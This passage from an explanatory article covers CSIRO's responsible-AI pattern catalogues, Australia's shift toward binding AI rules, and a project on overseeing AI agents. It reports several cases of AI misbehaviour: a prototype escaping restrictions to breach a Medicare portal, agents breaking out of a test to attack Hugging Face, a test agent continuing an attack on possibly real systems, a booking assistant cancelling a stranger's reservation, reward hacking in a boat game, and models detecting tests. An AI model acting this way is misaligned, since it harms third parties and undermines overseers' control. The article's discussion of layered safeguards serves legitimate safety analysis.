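*Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024), which the group published in a journal in 2025, adds a decision model for choosing among patterns. An architect can have an agent wait for explicit instructions or let it infer a user's goals from the context, and can have several agents cooperate by voting, taking separate roles or debating. Each form of cooperation needs a different way of assigning accountability. Other catalogues have since appeared, but there is no settled list of patterns. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) has 46 patterns in 12 categories, and *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) has 12 patterns.

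The group's question bank helps an organisation find its AI risks, which the patterns can then reduce. The group planned a tool that would suggest patterns based on a team's answers, and its chatbot for assessing AI risks draws on the question bank, the pattern catalogue and a database of AI incidents. *Integrating ESG and AI*, the 2024 assessment framework for investors, adds responsible AI to the environmental, social and governance (ESG) checks that many investors already make. An investor could ask the hiring company who is accountable for its rejections, and the company would have a financial reason to reply. The online version of CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* now lists investors among the people with a stake in AI systems, though the 2023 survey did not.

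Lu and Zhu wrote their second textbook, *Engineering AI Systems* (2025), with Len Bass and Ingo Weber. It covers architecture and how to run systems after release. The group's work on AgentOps identifies which parts of an agent's activity engineers need to track, according to CSIRO's *Responsible AI Engineering*.

### Guarantees, box-ticking and training

The main reason to prefer measurable technical methods is that patterns don't guarantee results. A company can recruit a diverse team, send it on an ethics course and still release a system that discriminates. Data61's former seL4 group had offered much stronger assurance with its mathematical proof.

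Zhu and Lu accept technical methods but complain that algorithms cover only some of the principles. Their longer list of patterns includes components that measure fairness, add random noise to protect privacy, or train models on encrypted data. The group has also published a catalogue of metrics for accountability. "Provably Unlearnable Data Examples", which Zhu co-wrote, won a distinguished paper award at a security conference in 2025.

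Fairness has no single measure, as the COMPAS dispute showed, and the same conflict arises in hiring. Suppose 100 men apply, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 women, of whom 25 are qualified. The system shortlists 40 qualified and 10 unqualified men, and 20 qualified and 5 unqualified women. It therefore shortlists 80 per cent of the qualified people in each group, and 80 per cent of those it shortlists from each group are qualified. But it also shortlists 20 per cent of the unqualified men and less than 7 per cent of the unqualified women. When the share of qualified people differs between the groups, no algorithm can equalise all three rates unless it never shortlists an unqualified person. The catalogue lets the team record which measure it chooses but offers little help in choosing one.

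The charge of box-ticking is harder to answer, because a busy team could go through the 63 patterns, tick those it already follows and call its system responsible. Lu and colleagues reported from their work with industry that organisations rely heavily on project teams to assess themselves, and that staff can see risk management as a "forced and meaningless roll-up". The survey criticises existing checklists and question lists as ad hoc prompts that leave practitioners to find their own solutions. The group's remedy is to attach a solution to each problem, repeat the assessment throughout a system's life and bring in independent reviewers.

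This is only a partial answer. The validator in the hiring example is difficult to fake because it either raises an alert or does not, but another pattern, "leadership commitment", is very easy to fake. The catalogue does include regulation and certification, which could force a company to do more, but governments and industry bodies have to introduce them. The group's own criticism of question lists may also apply to a question bank, unless an organisation acts on the answers.

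The most serious objection is that an organisation renting an advanced foundation model cannot inspect or change how its developer trained it. If the model learns to deceive or picks up dangerous abilities, it does so during that training. A guardrail may catch a bad message but cannot repair the model that produced it, and an AI verifier may have the same faults as the model it checks.

Lu and colleagues accept much of this. They write that problems may remain even after a customer adapts an outside model, because the customer does not control its training. An organisation can train its own model at great expense, or it can demand a bill of materials, which records where each component came from, and refuse components without one. The architecture also covers model makers, who can use human feedback to train a model to give more responsible answers.

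The same paper predicts that foundation models will absorb most of the components around them, perhaps leaving one very large model and a few other parts within ten years. It recommends small, separable components and adapters, which keep a system easy to modify, so that engineers can cope with the change. But the prediction strengthens the objection, because if the checks move inside the model, so does much of the responsibility that the catalogue placed outside it. Good engineering by customers would still matter for complaints, oversight and the decision to use AI at all, but it would do much less about a model that was already unsafe when they received it.

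### Evidence of use and evidence of effect

When the survey appeared, its authors were still planning to test whether the catalogue was usable and effective in industrial projects. The financial services paper comes closest to such a test. Its six authors, including one from the bank Westpac and one from the software company Atlassian, followed the development of a chatbot on IBM's Watson Assistant through six stages, from planning to monitoring, and matched the risks at each stage to patterns. One imagined user was an Indigenous person who wanted answers in English and an Indigenous language. The team could turn this need into a requirement that every response come with language options, and then test whether the chatbot met it.

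The exercise also exposed two gaps in the catalogue, which the authors filled with new patterns for testing a chatbot's ethical performance. They concluded that the exercise demonstrated the catalogue's usefulness in finding and reducing risks. The case supports the claim about finding risks, since it shows that people who know the catalogue can find a relevant pattern for most stages of a project. But it doesn't show that the risks fell, because the paper gives no count of errors or complaints and no comparison with a chatbot built without the patterns.

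The group evaluated the prize-winning architecture using its own risk-assessment chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. They matched the chatbot's parts to the architecture and concluded that the design was "complete and usable". The chatbot rejected irrelevant questions, showed its intermediate steps and let a human expert edit its answers. This is weak evidence, because the same team had designed the architecture and built the chatbot, and the registry of components was still under construction. Lu and colleagues tested the agent architecture somewhat better, by mapping it onto MetaGPT and HuggingGPT, two agent systems built by other people. The mapping suggests that the architecture can describe real agents, but it does not test whether the guardrails stop harmful actions.

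Evidence that people use the patterns is also thin, and none of it shows how many firms have changed a system because of one. The online catalogue includes a mapping to the European Union's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which should make it more useful to companies that have to comply with them. The first textbook reached third place among Amazon's AI best-sellers, according to the CSIRO staff profile *Qinghua Lu*. In 2023 the group was applying the catalogue to CSIRO's own AI projects. Zhu's profile mentions frameworks "adopted or referenced" in government and industry, which could include anything from redesigning a product to citing a framework in a footnote.

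These papers contain no evidence on whether systems built with the catalogue fail less. They report no trial comparing engineers who used the catalogue with engineers who didn't, and no record of incidents before and after an organisation adopted it. Researchers could use the hiring example to test this. They could ask comparable teams to build the same screening system, give only some of them the catalogue, and run the same applications through every system. They could then count how many qualified people each system wrongly rejected, and how many of those rejections the team noticed and corrected.

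## Advising the Australian government on AI rules and AI safety

Companies do not have to follow the pattern catalogue or most of the Australian government's published guidance on responsible AI, including several documents that Zhu helped to prepare. Since 2024, Australian politicians have disagreed about how much of this guidance should become law. In 2026, a security breach by an AI agent moved the government towards binding rules.

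### Voluntary standards and guidance

In September 2024 the government published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which has ten "guardrails". These are practices for organisations, not software components. Under the standard, an organisation should decide who is accountable for its AI, manage the risks, look after its data, test systems before and after release, and make sure a person can step in. It should also tell people when AI is involved in a decision about them and give them a way to challenge it. The remaining guardrails cover sharing information along the supply chain, keeping records that outsiders can check, and consulting the people affected.

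The later Guidance for AI Adoption condenses the ten guardrails into six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and keep humans in control. It is easier to follow, but the right to challenge a decision no longer has its own heading.

The other two documents are narrower. A late 2025 guide for businesses covers three ways to show that AI made or altered content: visible labels, watermarks, and information stored in the file about the content's origin. The national assurance framework, which federal, state and territory governments agreed to in June 2024, applies the eight ethics principles to the work of public agencies and gives them guidance on governance, data, risk, technical standards and procurement.

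CSIRO's part in this work is hard to measure. In its profile of Zhu, CSIRO credits him with contributing to the voluntary standard, to "AI assurance guidance", which probably means the national framework, and to the guidance on watermarks and labels. It does not list the adoption guidance, so any influence on that may have come through the earlier standard. It also does not explain whether he drafted text or commented on other people's drafts. The standard's emphasis on testing, records and supply chains resembles his group's research, but this is weak evidence of influence because international standards for managing AI cover the same ground.

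Some of the work on the standard probably took place inside CSIRO, because the National AI Centre, which was responsible for developing it, belonged to CSIRO until 1 July 2024. The Centre then moved to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The federal budget that May had set aside A$21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" centre and an AI advisory body. The move put the government's business guidance in the department that was also drafting its AI rules. It is unclear whether dissatisfaction with CSIRO contributed to the move. The Centre now turns the findings of the government's AI Safety Institute into practical advice for businesses and the public, according to the Institute's *About us* page.

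### Mandatory guardrails, and what replaced them

On the day it released the voluntary standard, the government also proposed making most of it compulsory. Ed Husic, then industry minister, published a consultation paper on ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for advanced general-purpose models. Nine matched those in the voluntary standard. The tenth required a conformity assessment, which certifies that a system complies, where the voluntary standard had called for consulting the people affected. The paper left open whether to amend existing laws, pass a framework law for other laws to draw on, or pass a single AI act.

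In its final report of November 2024, a Senate committee called for a dedicated AI law covering the whole economy, with a list of high-risk uses that would include general-purpose models, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. In their *Dissenting report*, two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, agreed that governing AI was one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but they wanted rules that would protect security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting AI's opportunities.

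The government moved closer to the dissenters' position in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws, with updates where necessary. It tabled its reply to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months after the report.

Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, argued for this approach in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in July 2026. He said AI will affect every part of society, so the regulators for consumer law, medical products, workplaces and online safety should each deal with it, using stronger powers where they need them. He called this "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors".

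That is a good argument for most uses of AI. A medicines regulator knows what a faulty diagnostic tool can do to a patient, and discrimination law applies to an employer whether or not software ranked the applicants. The argument works less well for the models themselves, because no sector's regulator is responsible for how an AI company trains a general-purpose model. Charlton compared AI to aircraft, which need a certificate of airworthiness before they fly, and said that unaligned AI should not enter critical infrastructure, but the approach he was defending had no equivalent certificate for AI.

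Husic, by then a backbencher, welcomed the government's testing of AI models but thought it had waited too long. He told Sky News, "We just let 12 months waltz right on past us" (Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young, *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*).

In the same speech, Charlton had urged the country to act while AI's misbehaviour was "still confined to the testing lab". But AI had already misbehaved outside the lab in June, when an OpenAI prototype bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into a section of a Medicare statistics portal that held private files. OpenAI told the government in September, through a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

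On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and binding standards for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported. Some of these commit it only to considering a measure, such as a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that took no reasonable steps to stop harm its model caused.

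| | 2024 proposal | Approach from December 2025 | Plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | Developers and users of high-risk AI, and makers of advanced general-purpose models | Anyone whom existing law covers | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Main duties | Ten guardrails, including testing, records and conformity assessment | Those in consumer, privacy, safety and other laws | Independent evaluation, security controls and rapid reporting of incidents |
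| Who would enforce them | Undecided | Existing regulators | A new AI safety regulator |

Supporters of a general AI law would not get one under the plan. A company that uses AI to reject job applicants would still be subject only to existing law, unless it also develops frontier models. The 2024 guardrails might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the model was a prototype in training and not a product on the Australian market. The breach therefore strengthens the case for regulating developers much more than the case for regulating everyone who uses AI. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents.

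That inquiry was the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. According to *From patchwork to playbook* by Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), both houses of Parliament set it up on 20 August 2026. This was before the government knew of the breach. In October the committee advised Albanese to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, including creating a safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. None of these recommendations is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

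### Where CSIRO stood

News reports on the joint committee mention evidence from OpenAI, unions, industry and researchers but not CSIRO, which may still have made a submission. It is also unclear whether Whittle, who ran Data61 throughout the 2024 consultation, took a public position on mandatory guardrails. He left shortly before the government abandoned them.

Zhu's work on the voluntary documents doesn't show that he preferred voluntary rules, since an engineer can help write a voluntary standard while hoping that Parliament makes it compulsory. The methods are much the same either way, because a company needs logs and monitoring to report incidents whether or not the law requires it to report them.

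Zhu's role on the expert panel of the *International AI Safety Report* is also technical. World leaders asked for the report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated panel members, and Zhu represents Australia. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorses no policy. Panel members, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups commented on a full draft, and the writers decided what to use. The report's conclusions are therefore not necessarily those of Zhu or Australia.

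The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes the problem that Australian ministers faced. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may be harmed first. Bengio and his colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They also found that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often detect when they are being tested. This is a problem for any regulator that depends on such tests, including the one Australia now plans.

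### The Safety Institute and the alignment project

The Australian AI Safety Institute, which began work in 2026, will carry out the independent assessments under the November plan, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The philosopher Kate Conroy heads the institute, which is part of the industry department. It tests advanced models, advises regulators and works with institutes abroad, but has no power to regulate. Its technical partners include CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security and intelligence agency.

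The Institute's budget is A$29.4 million over four years. Weatherall (2026), a law professor, responded to Charlton's speech in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* and compared this budget with the British institute's, which was about A$460 million in a single spending review. Singapore spends about A$11 million a year, around 50% more than Australia's yearly average. Weatherall doubted that the money was enough even before the government gave the Institute a part in enforcing binding rules. After the November announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the Institute would find people to do the testing. CSIRO is an obvious place to look, even after Data61's staff losses.

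CSIRO leads a project on alignment with support from the Institute and partners in Britain. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend, not just what their instructions say. Charlton illustrated the difference with a boat-racing game from 2016, in which OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI system for scoring points. The system found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting targets and catching fire, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

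The project is about how humans can oversee and verify capable AI at scale. An agent that writes software or manages accounts may take thousands of steps, and an organisation may run many agents at once, so nobody can read everything they do. Overseers have to rely on samples, automatic checks or other AI systems, and they need some way to know whether those can be trusted.

Charlton said in July that he expected results "later this year". In mid-August Zhu wrote that he and his colleagues were still working with the Institute on one aspect of the problem. It is not clear whether they have published results since.

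### Zhu's case for several safeguards

Zhu set out his own view in CSIRO's *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (2026), which he wrote for The Conversation. His most ordinary example is an Australian who asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The gym's website showed limits on how far ahead people could book, but the software behind it did not enforce them, so the assistant booked further ahead than the gym allowed. When the user asked to be moved up a waiting list, the assistant cancelled somebody else's reservation without being told to.

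Zhu thinks adding rules such as "never cancel other people's bookings" helps but cannot be enough, since nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find. An agent also has to recognise when a rule applies. He cites security tests in which Anthropic told its agents that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly given them access to real systems. One model noticed signs that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that this could still be part of the exercise, and continued its attack.

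Bengio proposes having a different kind of AI do the checking. His "Scientist AI" would estimate what is true and what a proposed action would probably lead to, without acting in the world or pursuing goals. A system built around it could block any action that seemed too likely to do harm. This is promising because judging a plan is often easier than foreseeing it. Few people would have thought to forbid the gym agent's trick in advance, but Zhu points out that the problem is easy to recognise once a plan includes cancelling another person's booking. A supervisor without goals should also have less reason than an ordinary agent to hide something or to side with the system it is checking.

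The AI supervisor can still be wrong, and Zhu concludes that alignment "cannot depend on one AI becoming perfectly trustworthy". CSIRO wants to combine AI supervisors with software rules, cyber security, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps. At the gym, the booking system might block one member from cancelling another's place. If that failed, the supervisor could object to the plan, or the agent might have to ask its user before doing anything that affects someone else. The gym could also hold a cancelled place for an hour so its owner could reclaim it.

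Zhu and Bengio disagree less than this might suggest, since Zhu would happily use a Scientist AI as one of the safeguards. Bengio focuses on making the supervisor itself trustworthy, while Zhu focuses on building a system that remains safe when the supervisor makes a mistake.

The difficulty for Zhu is that safeguards can fail together. Suppose three safeguards each miss one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if they share a weakness that lets five in every hundred harmful actions past all three, at least fifty times as many will get through. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would not stop those five.

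Anthropic's tests show how this could happen. Its staff presumably believed that the test environment was sealed, and that belief could explain both the open connection and the false briefing. A supervisor given the same briefing might well have approved the attack, and so might a person who read only the supervisor's summary. The risk is greater still if a company builds the supervisor and the agent from the same model.

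The variety of safeguards matters more than their number. The gym's permission check does not depend on anyone understanding the agent's plan, and holding the cancelled place helps even after every other check has failed. Zhu's list has this variety, and he writes of comparing different sources of evidence instead of trusting any one approach. But his article gives no failure rates and no method for finding weaknesses that the safeguards share. CSIRO could look for them by testing every safeguard against the same harmful plans and counting how many plans got past all of them, though some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

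### National control

Finally, Zhu argues that organisations and countries may need to govern their own supervisor systems instead of leaving them to an overseas AI company, and that people should keep "sovereign control over the power to intervene and stop" an AI system. He cites another incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to use advanced models to work out what had happened, the models' built-in guardrails blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. A defender who controls its own safeguards can change them in an emergency.

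The Medicare breach, which came to light after Zhu's article, is a second reason. OpenAI controlled the monitoring, so Australia did not learn of the breach until OpenAI told it about three months later. But an Australian supervisor would not have been monitoring a model in training at an American company. It could have protected the portal only if the agency had installed it there as an extra layer of security. National control is most useful for agents that Australian organisations run themselves, and even then the supervisor may rely on a foreign model.

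Australia would have more influence over models that companies train within its borders. Anthropic wants to make the country its second home for training, according to Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young. The joint committee's October letter proposed requiring any company that trains models in Australia to give the country's security agencies early access to its new models. The committee's final report also recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Australian researchers would need such capacity to run their own supervisors.
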